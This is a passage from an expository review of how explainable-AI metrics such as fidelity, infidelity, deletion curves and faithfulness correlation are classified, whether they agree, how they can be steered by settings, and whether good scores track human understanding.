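Dembinsky and colleagues could not find the metrics by searching for them directly. Researchers usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method, and a search for "XAI" on Google Scholar returns over 200,000 results. They therefore looked for surveys first and followed the references backwards:

| Route | Papers found | Papers included |
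|---|---|---|
| Search of three databases, last run in January 2025 | 732 (673 without duplicates) | 6 |
| Manual search | 65 | 39 |
| References in papers already found | 633 | 317 |

The review reports that 1,459 papers were considered, 866 were read in full and 362 were included. The numbers in its flow chart add up to 1,430 papers and 853 full texts, with the same 362 included. Papers were included only if they proposed a metric or a new variant of one, so the totals for each kind of metric show how often researchers proposed one, not how often anyone used one.

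The review merges metrics that work in similar ways into 41 groups and classifies each group in three separate respects. One is the property: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency or efficiency. Another is the type of explanation: feature attributions, examples, surrogates, concepts or text. The third, which the review calls contextuality, is how far the metric depends on the model and data or intervenes in them. It has five levels:

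| Level | What the metric requires | Example | Groups | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Only the explanation and the input | Entropy of the attributions | 13 | 124 |
| II | The model's outputs or internal activations | Agreement between surrogate and model | 13 | 150 |
| III | Changes to the input | Deletion curve | 7 | 118 |
| IV | Changes to the model | Parameter randomisation | 6 | 25 |
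| V | Special data or a special model | Planted features | 2 | 131 |

The last column adds up the publications listed for each group. The total is 548, because one publication can appear in several groups.

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, metrics at levels I to III evaluate an explanation where people use it, while those at levels IV and V test the explanation method under altered or specially arranged conditions. A lender who wants to check the explanation of one refusal would look mainly at the first three levels, and a researcher comparing methods might use all five. The boundary is less clear for human annotations, which the review puts at level V, because if somebody marks the relevant parts of a real application, a program can score the explanation of the lender's actual model.

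Two of the 41 groups also seem to be listed at each other's level. The review lists the group that measures the information an explanation shares with the model's output at level I, although that level excludes access to the model. It lists the group that measures the information an explanation shares with the input at level II, although this measurement requires no model. Swapping them would still leave 13 groups at each level.

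### Where metrics are common and where they are scarce

Fidelity has 18 groups, plausibility 12, continuity six, parsimony five, coverage and consistency two each, and efficiency one. These add up to 46 rather than 41 because five groups count fully towards two properties.

A level with more groups has not necessarily received more research. Level V has only two groups but more references than level I, which has 13. One of the two groups at level V is comparison with a reference answer in the data; 69 publications took that answer from human annotations and 50 took it from synthetic data. Five of the 41 groups account for 57% of all references, and eight groups have only one reference each.

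Some of the pattern follows from the definitions. A program can count the features in an explanation without running the model, so parsimony metrics belong at the first two levels. Continuity concerns the effects of a change, so all of its metrics alter either the input or the model. Fidelity has so many metrics partly because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it, so a large number of metrics does not mean that researchers can measure a property well.

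The clearest shortage is of metrics that work for more than one type of explanation. By the review's count, 19 groups of metrics apply to only one type. Many other entries in its table mean only that Dembinsky and colleagues think a metric could be adapted. They see the shortage as a missed opportunity, because researchers who study one type of explanation seldom borrow metrics from those who study another.

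Text has the fewest metrics in the review, but the real shortage is probably smaller. Tests that plant a hint in a question or cut short a model's written reasoning date from 2023, well before the final database search, but they are not among the 41 groups. Much of that work comes from language model research, and a search that starts from surveys of explainable AI and follows their references can easily miss it.

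### Four rejected metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues rejected four metrics that they had found in the literature:

- Alignment is the correlation between a heatmap and the image it explains. A program that returned the image itself would get a perfect score without explaining anything.
- Explanatory power applies to text. A program turns the word attributions for each document into a list of numbers, classifies the document by its nearest neighbours, and reports the accuracy. The result depends on the model as well as the explanation, and it measures usefulness for another task.
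- Feature diversity is the share of features that change somewhere in a whole collection of counterfactuals. It is unclear whether a high value is good. If a lender's model used only debt, the counterfactuals would have no reason to change anything else.
- Mutual information, as one paper applied it to counterfactuals, rewards changes to features that are unrelated to one another. Related features often change together in real life. An applicant who stays another year in a job may also earn more, and this metric would penalise a counterfactual that includes both changes.

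The metric based on mutual information appears to still be in use as "diversity", Liedeker and colleagues' term for the independence of the features changed within one counterfactual.

The objection to explanatory power is that it mixes the model with the explanation. The same objection applies to overlap with human annotations, which the review keeps. But overlap still measures plausibility, one of the seven properties, while accuracy at classifying documents doesn't correspond to any of them.

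### Eight metrics in three schemes

The table shows where eight metrics belong in three of the schemes. For Co-12 it gives only the main property:

| Metric | Co-12 | Velmurugan and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Correctness | Internal correctness | Fidelity, level III |
| Agreement between surrogate and model | Completeness | External correctness | Fidelity, level II |
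| Score for finding planted features | Correctness | Realism of the explanation | Fidelity, level V |
| Overlap with human annotations | Coherence | Realism of the explanation | Plausibility, level V |
| Data randomisation test | Contrastivity | No criterion | Fidelity, level IV |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Continuity | Sensitivity | Continuity, level III |
| Entropy of the attributions | Covariate complexity | Parsimony | Parsimony, level I |
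| Running time | Left out | Computation time | Efficiency, level II |

The schemes put the deletion curve and the local Lipschitz estimate in equivalent categories but give those categories different names. Agreement between surrogate and model counts as completeness in one scheme and correctness in another, although the calculation is the same. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests, one that randomises the model's weights and one that shuffles the training labels. Nauta and colleagues put the first under correctness and the second under contrastivity, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues put both under fidelity.

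Metrics that score an explanation's overlap with a marked region are the hardest to classify. Quantus puts them in a separate category, localisation, which Dembinsky and colleagues equate with plausibility. That is right when people marked the region. But when the marked region is a planted feature, they count the score from the same formula as fidelity. Their scheme therefore classifies these metrics by what the score means, whereas the localisation category groups them by how the score is calculated.

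Velmurugan and colleagues do not classify either kind of mask under fidelity to the model, because a model may not have learned the true pattern in its data. That caution is unnecessary if an experiment has shown that the model depends on the planted feature, as Yang and Kim's did.

"Axiomatic" causes a different problem, because an axiom can concern any property. Honegger's axioms for comparing LIME and SHAP included these three:

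- Identical inputs must get identical explanations.
- Similar inputs must get similar explanations.
- Different inputs must get different explanations.

Dembinsky and colleagues assign them to consistency, continuity and plausibility respectively. They drop the axiomatic category and classify its metrics by the properties they measure. For example, they place the completeness gap with infidelity in a group under fidelity. This makes the scheme more coherent, but it no longer shows which metrics test a formal rule.

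Some metrics measure two properties. A counterfactual that changes little is both shorter and easier to believe, so the review counts the size of the change towards parsimony and plausibility. It counts the requirement that different inputs get different explanations mainly towards plausibility and partly towards fidelity. The alarm, max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3, shows why both classifications are reasonable. Over its eight on-off inputs, Shapley values give eight different explanations. Occlusion gives the same explanation when both smoke detectors are on as when both are off, because removing one detector changes nothing in either case, so half of the inputs share their explanation with another input. People would find this odd, which lowers plausibility, and occlusion leaves out something about the model, which lowers fidelity.

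It is not always clear why a metric is listed under two categories. The review lists actionability under both plausibility and fidelity, although a constraint that keeps race fixed can improve the actionability score while hiding a model's dependence on race.

### How useful the schemes are

A classification should help people choose metrics, show where metrics are missing and prevent them from counting the same evidence twice.

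To choose a metric, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend starting with the type of explanation and then picking the properties that matter most, with fidelity as the default. The user then compares the descriptions of the remaining metrics and applies several of them, using a random explanation for reference. If a user wants to test the fidelity of a feature attribution for the alarm but cannot alter the model or build special data, only four of the 41 groups fully meet all these conditions.

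This is a large reduction, but the hardest choices remain. One of the four groups contains infidelity, whose result for explanations A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and B = (0, 0, 0.4) depends on how many sensors the program removes at a time. Another contains both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which can rank A and B in opposite orders. Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness because they consider the two too closely connected to evaluate separately. For the alarm, however, evaluating them separately reveals the difference between A and B.

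Velmurugan and colleagues list necessity and sufficiency as separate criteria, and their guidelines state which data, models and explanations suit most of the 20 criteria. Their example is a company that predicts problems in its business processes and wants to know which features a prediction needs and which are enough to produce it. Necessity and sufficiency are the right criteria for this, but the guidelines contain no established procedure for testing either on data recorded over time. Velmurugan and colleagues suggest that the company test internal correctness instead, which would not fully answer its question. They had found only one paper on necessity and sufficiency, partly because they searched only for work on tabular data. DeYoung and colleagues had already measured similar properties for text.

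Schemes are better at showing gaps, but only within their own categories. For example, the 2026 review clearly shows that few metrics exist for concepts, but it cannot show that hardly anyone measures whether explanations are equally good for men and women, because fairness is not one of its seven properties. The Co-12 list exposed a different kind of gap, in what researchers measure.

Double counting matters most when several metrics are combined into one score. For the alarm, infidelity is the square of the completeness gap when the program removes all three sensors at once, so A beats B on both. A scorecard with separate categories for axioms and faithfulness would count this single result twice in A's favor. Grouping similar metrics, as Dembinsky and colleagues do, prevents this mistake. But a scorecard that averages the results for each of their seven properties can still count one number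 twice, because the size of a counterfactual's change counts toward both parsimony and plausibility. Most studies avoid the problem by reporting each metric separately. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for a combined score but no agreement on how to calculate one.

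## Whether the metrics agree, and why they disagree

The ranking of explanations A and B of the alarm depends on which fidelity metric is used, but the alarm is a deliberately difficult case. To see how metrics behave on real models, researchers score the same explanations with several metrics and compare the rankings. They also test the metrics themselves, a practice they call meta-evaluation.

### How closely the rankings match

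An early study by Tomsett and colleagues in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to metrics for heatmaps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it found that these metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

*DocXEval*, from October 2026, found more agreement. It used 17 metrics to score 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets of documents, such as forms and receipts, then calculated the rank correlation between metrics that measure the same property. Five fidelity metrics correlated strongly with one another: AOPC, the area between two removal curves, sufficiency, the faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation. Faithfulness correlation also ranked the methods almost identically whether it removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, so the size of the removed sets mattered much less than it does for the alarm.

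Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the other fidelity metrics. This doesn't show that they measure something different, because their scores varied too little to produce a meaningful ranking. Monotonicity is 1 if the output moves steadily in one direction as features change, and 0 if it doesn't. Even one small reversal gives a 0, and most explanations scored 0. Infidelity was nearly the same for every method except the two based on attention.

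The strong correlations may overstate how much the metrics agree. AOPC and the area between the curves are partly the same calculation, because both use the curve for removing the most important features first. All five metrics also used the same feature groups and replacement values. If those replacements create inputs unlike the training data, they distort all five scores together, and the shared error can look like agreement.

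Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared existing metrics with one that works differently. Their idea is that an explanation which describes how a model uses its features should make it possible to rebuild the model's predictions. For attributions, the procedure is:

1. Compute attributions for many training inputs.
2. For each feature, average the attributions of inputs with similar values of that feature. This gives a curve from the feature's value to its typical effect.
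3. For a new input, read each feature's effect off its curve and add the effects to a constant.
4. Compare the sums with the model's outputs on inputs that played no part in the first three steps.

The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the model's output)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the model's average output, and a negative score is worse than that.

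The alarm has only eight possible on-off inputs, so every step can use all of them. Occlusion gives a smoke detector 1 when only that detector is on and 0 when both are on, which averages 0.5. The alarm rebuilt from these averages has the same formula as LIME's surrogate, 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.4·x3, and an R² of 0.73. Shapley values with a baseline of 0 average 0.75 for each detector, and the alarm rebuilt from them has an R² of only 0.59. Occlusion, the method behind B, therefore does better than Shapley values, the method behind A, although Shapley values would also reach 0.73 if they compared each input with the average of the data.

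No sum of separate effects can score above 0.73 for the alarm, because the effect of one smoke detector depends on the other. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the partial dependence plot, a known type of curve, always reaches this limit when features are independent. Comparing an explanation's score with the limit shows whether a low score comes from a poor explanation or from a model that can't be described by adding up effects. On real data, where features are related, the limit no longer holds, and 48% of the scores from other methods exceeded it.

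They compared four explanation methods on 13 tabular datasets, with four types of model and 20 ways of splitting the data. This makes 1,040 cells, in each of which all the methods explain the same model. The table gives the rank correlation between the new metric and five established ones:

| Established metric | All cells pooled | Within each cell, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 |
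| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Gini index | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | −0.09 | 0.00 |

The right-hand column matters more to someone choosing a method for a given model. The pooled column also reflects differences between datasets, which probably explains why infidelity looks so weak there. Infidelity is measured in squared units of the output, so a model that predicts large numbers gets large values whatever the explanation. Within cells, the two fidelity metrics agree moderately with the new one, while the metrics for continuity and brevity hardly agree with it, as one would expect of metrics for different properties.

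Infidelity correlated with nothing in *DocXEval* but did about as well as faithfulness correlation here. The two studies added different noise to very different inputs. A finding that infidelity is unreliable therefore applies only to the version of the metric and the kind of data tested.

### Testing a metric on explanations of known quality

A correlation can't show which of two conflicting metrics is wrong. To find out, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether each metric preferred the original. They added random noise to the curves, in proportion to each curve's own variation. In a harsher test, they shuffled the values along each curve, so that the sizes of the effects stayed the same but belonged to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric preferred the undamaged explanation, where guessing would score 50%:

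| Metric | Moderate noise | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 96% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 89% | 35% |
| Gini index | 36% | 29% |
| Entropy | 33% | 28% |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled version a better score. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because its small perturbations mainly test the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Entropy and the Gini index usually gave the damaged explanation a better score in both tests, because noise tends to inflate the attributions of a few features and so makes the explanation more concentrated. These two metrics were not meant to measure fidelity, but the result is a reason not to include them in an overall quality score.

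The test is limited because a metric can pass it by detecting a side effect of the damage. Max-sensitivity did almost as well as the best fidelity metrics, although a constant explanation gets a perfect Max-sensitivity score. Noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, and a continuity metric like Max-sensitivity is sensitive to jaggedness.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, don't damage the explanation directly. Their framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs the input or the model, computes new explanations and checks how the metric's scores change. A disturbance is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. For the model, for example, the program multiplies every weight by a random number that averages 1 and varies either very little or a lot. A good metric should ignore the first kind of disturbance and react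 to the second. Four measurements, each between 0 and 1, capture this:

- after a minor disturbance, how similar the scores are to the original ones, according to a statistical test
- after a minor disturbance, how often each explanation method keeps its rank
- after a disruptive one, how different the scores are, according to the same test
- after a disruptive one, how often the score gets worse

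The final score is the average of the four. The table shows it for five of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet photographs, along with the two measurements that are easiest to interpret. All the figures average the results of disturbing the input and disturbing the model:

| Metric | Final score | Ranks kept after minor disturbance | Scores worse after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 71% | 72% |
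| Parameter randomisation | 0.70 | 96% | 63% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 93% | 23% |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 100% | 17% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 34% | 51% |

Faithfulness correlation did worst of the ten metrics. Explanation methods kept their rank 34% of the time, which is about what chance would give, since a random ordering of the three methods tested would keep a method's rank one time in three. Yet the same metric did best in Selbæk and Hammer's test. Their datasets had between 5 and 57 features, while a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so scores on photographs probably depend much more on which sets of pixels are randomly sampled.

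One of the four measurements is questionable. MetaQuantus treats a high average p-value from the statistical test as a sign that the scores are similar. But when a disturbance causes only small random changes, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Even a very good metric would then score about 0.5 on this measurement, as most of the tested metrics did. The last measurement is also unfair to entropy, which measures brevity, because there is no reason to expect longer explanations from a disturbed model.

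Hedström and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation. Without the true explanation, they can test whether a metric is reliable but not whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. For example, a "metric" that ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted would get a final score close to 0.9, higher than any real metric in the benchmark. Its value would hardly change after a minor disturbance and would nearly always fall after a disruptive one. All explanation methods would tie both before and after the disturbance, so their ranks would never change.

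### Measurement error or different questions

The metrics might disagree because fidelity is a single quantity that each measures with some error. If so, better sampling and more natural replacements should bring their rankings closer together. Alternatively, the metrics might measure different properties, in which case they would disagree even if every calculation were exact.

The first account fits the unstable ranks of faithfulness correlation on photographs. It can't explain the alarm, where every score is exact and A and B still change places. Shanklin and colleagues prove the point more generally with a model that has four on-off features and an output of 20 when all of them are on. Switching a feature on never lowers the output, so the result doesn't depend on odd behaviour by the model. They compare three attributions, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

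| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric has a different top scorer, shown in bold, and no amount of extra sampling would change that. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but it does not show that they are common.

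To locate the source of the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write fidelity metrics in one general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

fidelity of an explanation = aggregation, over all comparisons, of the assessments

The comparisons are the changed inputs on which the program runs the model. The assessment says what counts as a good response to each one, and the aggregation turns the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of the eight are:

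| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly perturbed inputs | Squared error of the predicted fall, counted as a penalty | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size removed | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | All named features removed | Fall in the output | None needed |
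| AOPC | Top features removed step by step | Fall in the output | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Output that remains, minus the original output | None needed |

The table shows why two metrics can disagree. Comprehensiveness and AOPC assess each comparison in the same way and differ only in which features the program removes. Comprehensiveness tests the explanation as a claim that the output depends on the named features, whereas sufficiency tests it as a claim that those features are enough to produce the output.

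One objection is that part of the conclusion follows from how the functional is defined. Shanklin and colleagues say that all eight metrics use the model's behaviour as the standard of accuracy. But their rules allow an assessment to use the model only through its outputs, so they could not have included a metric that examined the network's internal computation. The functional also excludes ROAR, because ROAR retrains the model.

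Their argument for the second account doesn't depend on the functional alone. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model's behaviour is accurate.
2. Accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim.
3. A list of attributions or a set of features doesn't make a definite claim by itself.
4. So the demand for fidelity is incomplete until the purpose of the explanation supplies the claim.
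5. Metrics that assume different claims can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong, and the question is which claim fits the purpose.

Someone could object that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, and an engineer may need to know how each one does so. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this as a rival idea of fidelity, but none of their eight metrics uses it.

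The second step is hard to deny. A researcher could try to avoid it by testing an explanation against several claims and averaging the results, but would then have to justify the weights in that average too.

The third step is the most open to challenge, because many methods, such as occlusion, define what their numbers mean. Wang and Wang argue that a metric can fairly judge an explanation only if the two have compatible goals. They would not mark the gradient down because its values don't add up to the output, since they were never meant to. On this view, the method's definition is enough to establish what the metric should test, without considering the explanation's purpose. But a metric that tests only whether a method meets its own definition mostly checks that the numbers were calculated correctly, and a refused loan applicant doesn't see that definition. We still need to know the explanation's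 purpose to decide whether those numbers were worth calculating.

The fourth step assumes that a purpose is specific enough to pick out a claim, and the rules on refusing credit test that assumption. On the fifth step, some disagreement between metrics is error. For example, two researchers who agree on which pixels to remove but fill the gaps differently may be trying to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues accept that different choices of replacement can reflect either error or a difference in what is being measured.

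The two accounts are therefore compatible, and a researcher can often tell which one applies by using larger samples and better replacements. If the rankings then converge, the disagreement came from error, but if they stabilize in different orders, the metrics are testing different claims.

### Explaining a refusal of credit

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The regulation's official commentary requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal demand for fidelity. Fidelity also serves the law's aim of discouraging discrimination, since a lender could otherwise hide a forbidden reason behind a harmless one.

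Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values then divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains a fidelity metric, and one can ask whether the law supports the reasons it selects.

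The first choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, which favours a profile that only just qualifies. One example in the commentary uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference near the threshold is better justified. The law doesn't require one, though, because the commentary's other example uses the average of all applicants.

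The second choice is how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice with two reasons could name several pairs:

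| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in risk if both are corrected | Risk left unexplained if only these remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments, credit use | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The third column shows comprehensiveness and the fourth shows sufficiency. The bank's procedure selects the first pair, which also scores best on sufficiency. The second pair scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting credit use removes the full 4 points.

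The notice is also legally meant to help applicants improve their record and catch mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the figure for credit use were wrong, the bank's notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it alone would lower the risk more than correcting either of the named factors. This is a reason not to divide joint effects among the factors. But scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone fails when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero, like the smoke detectors in B.

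The purpose of the notice narrows the choice of reference but doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and the aggregation for later work. A lender can use their approach to identify which choices it has to defend, but may still be left with more than one defensible metric.

### Choosing settings to get a result

When several settings are defensible, a researcher can try them all and publish the one that favours a preferred method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how easy this is. They scored layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the gradient and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) by the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better. They varied how many pixels the program removes at a time, what it puts in their place, and whether it rescales the attributions first. The options were all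 common in published work and gave 18 combinations.

On handwritten digits, the gradient came first with a score of 20.23 and LRP came last with 25.19. Replacing pixels with a blur instead of random noise put LRP first with 19.31 and moved the gradient to 22.96. On a set of small medical images called PneumoniaMNIST, a suitable choice of settings could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
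|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Steering did not always work. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first in all the steered results. But its average rank over all 18 combinations was the worst of the three, so some settings must have put another method ahead, and the search did not select them.

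Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. Averaging makes it harder for a method to benefit from one favourable setting, but it takes a lot of computing. Someone also still has to choose the settings, and adding several similar ones that favour one method would improve its average.

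Averaging also assumes the first account of disagreement, that the settings are different attempts to measure one thing. If that is true, the average is a better estimate than any single setting. If the settings test different claims, the average may not measure anything anyone wants to know. For the alarm, faithfulness correlation ranks A and B in one order under single removals and in the opposite order under paired removals, so their average ranks are equal. A technician planning for a single failure would learn nothing from that tie.

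A few reporting rules would prevent most of this steering:

- State what the explanation is supposed to claim, and choose the metric to match, before computing any scores. Shanklin and colleagues want papers to publish these choices with their justification.
- Choose the replacement values by a rule that ignores the explanations. *DocXEval* replaced random parts of each document and used the values that harmed the model's accuracy least, on the assumption that extra harm comes from unfamiliar inputs. The rule has a flaw, since a replacement that fails to remove information also does little harm, but nobody can use it to favour a particular explanation method.
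- Report the ranking under every setting tried, for each dataset separately, and not only the average. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that an average over datasets can hide important differences.
- Report the settings of the explanation method as well. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this.

These rules rely on researchers' honesty, because a researcher can still run the tests privately and then report the settings that performed best as if they had been fixed in advance. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of standardised results, which would let readers compare a paper's settings with those used by other researchers.

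## Whether good scores mean that people understand the model

Researchers who use a metric in place of tests with people assume that explanations with better scores also do more for the people who read them. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, call scores used this way proxy scores, and point out that few studies have checked the assumption. A check needs two numbers for the same explanations, a computed score and a measurement taken from people. That measurement can concern at least four outcomes:

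- Prediction: can people say what the model will do with new inputs?
- Task performance: do people make better decisions when they have the model and its explanations?
- Satisfaction: do people find the explanations clear and helpful?
- Trust: are people willing to rely on the model?

People's preference, trust, self-rated understanding and performance often diverge, so a metric can track one and miss another. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted one of two decision aids but performed better with the other. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describe users who rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether a network relied more on the picture or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, close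 to the 50% expected from guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

Even for a single outcome, the result depends on which questions people are asked. A technician might use an explanation of the alarm to predict the effect of failures. B = (0, 0, 0.4) would give the right prediction for losing one smoke detector, and A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) would give the right prediction for losing both. Infidelity computed by removing one input at a time would therefore be a good proxy for the technician's score on questions about one detector, but a bad one for questions about both.

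### Studies that compare existing methods

Most of the evidence comes from studies that score several explanation methods and test whether people do better with the ones that score well.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured task performance by asking 320 lay participants to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy correlated with pointing game scores at 0.21 and with intersection over union at 0.22. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on pictures of dog breeds and for a second method on both collections.

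These two metrics measure overlap with a box that people drew around the object, so the study tested plausibility, not fidelity. It also calculated the correlations only on photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The right answer was always "yes", so the correlations can't show whether a better heatmap helps people catch a mistake. A more telling result comes from a group that saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. On ImageNet, 72.1% of this group's decisions were correct, compared with 72.6% for the Grad-CAM group.

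In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how well 1,150 participants could predict a model's answers across three tasks. In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the model's answers and heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, since a heatmap could give the answer away. A method's usefulness is the accuracy of people who trained with its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without any.

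The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background. After three sessions, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. The second task was to tell two families of leaves apart. Plain gradients, one of the least useful methods for the huskies, tied for first on this task. The third task used two species of fox that the network often confused, and no method helped reliably.

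Colin and colleagues compared the methods' usefulness with their deletion scores and found a weak and, if anything, negative relation. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. With only six methods per task, the negative direction may be due to chance, but a strong positive relation would probably have been visible.

They suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what matters there. A heatmap that marks the ears doesn't show whether the network responds to their pointed shape or their large size. They also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. With only three tasks, though, any other difference between the foxes and the other two tasks would produce a similar correlation. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues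 (2020) had reached a compatible result in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Heatmaps helped their participants notice some features that a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

Kares, Speith and colleagues measured three of the four outcomes in one experiment in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025). Their 166 participants, all with a degree and a background in information technology, each saw heatmaps from one method. For 12 image classes, they estimated how often the network was right and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

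| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method came first, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questionnaires did not favor any method. Guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics, but the Grad-CAM group performed best. The differences in performance were small, and Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation on single images was not significant.

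Kares and colleagues also checked, within each group, whether people judged the network more accurately on classes whose heatmaps had better scores. For every metric except the deletion score and the share of the heatmap inside a box around the object, better scores were significantly associated with less accurate judgments in at least one group. Less stable heatmaps were associated with more accurate judgments in two of the three groups, although continuity metrics rate stable heatmaps as better. But each metric had only 12 values per group, one for each class, and classes differ in many other ways.

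A reversed scale may explain one puzzle in these results. Guided backpropagation had the lowest entropy, which indicates a concise heatmap, but also the highest "sparseness", which Kares and colleagues read as the opposite. The two metrics would agree if the sparseness score were a Gini index, for which higher values indicate a more concise heatmap. Two of the surprising associations would then be expected, and guided backpropagation would lead on five metrics.

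Evidence from professional users is scarcer. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined Shapley-value explanations with analysts in high-stakes work. After controlling for case difficulty, model error and analyst experience, standard metrics had no positive association with how clear analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. Analysts were less confident with sparser explanations, which contradicts the usual argument that brevity makes explanations easier to grasp. Lower confidence isn't always bad, however, since a short explanation may leave a careful analyst with justified doubts.

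A proxy that works at first may also stop working once developers compete on it. Schuff and colleagues studied a public leaderboard that ranks question-answering systems by how well their answers, and the sentences they select as evidence, match those that people chose. They had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, and most correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between the ratings and the leaderboard's main score also fell over successive 12-month windows, and became negative for some ratings. This fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. However, with ten real systems and five raters for each, the correlation in each window is based on very little data.

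### Varying correctness and nothing else

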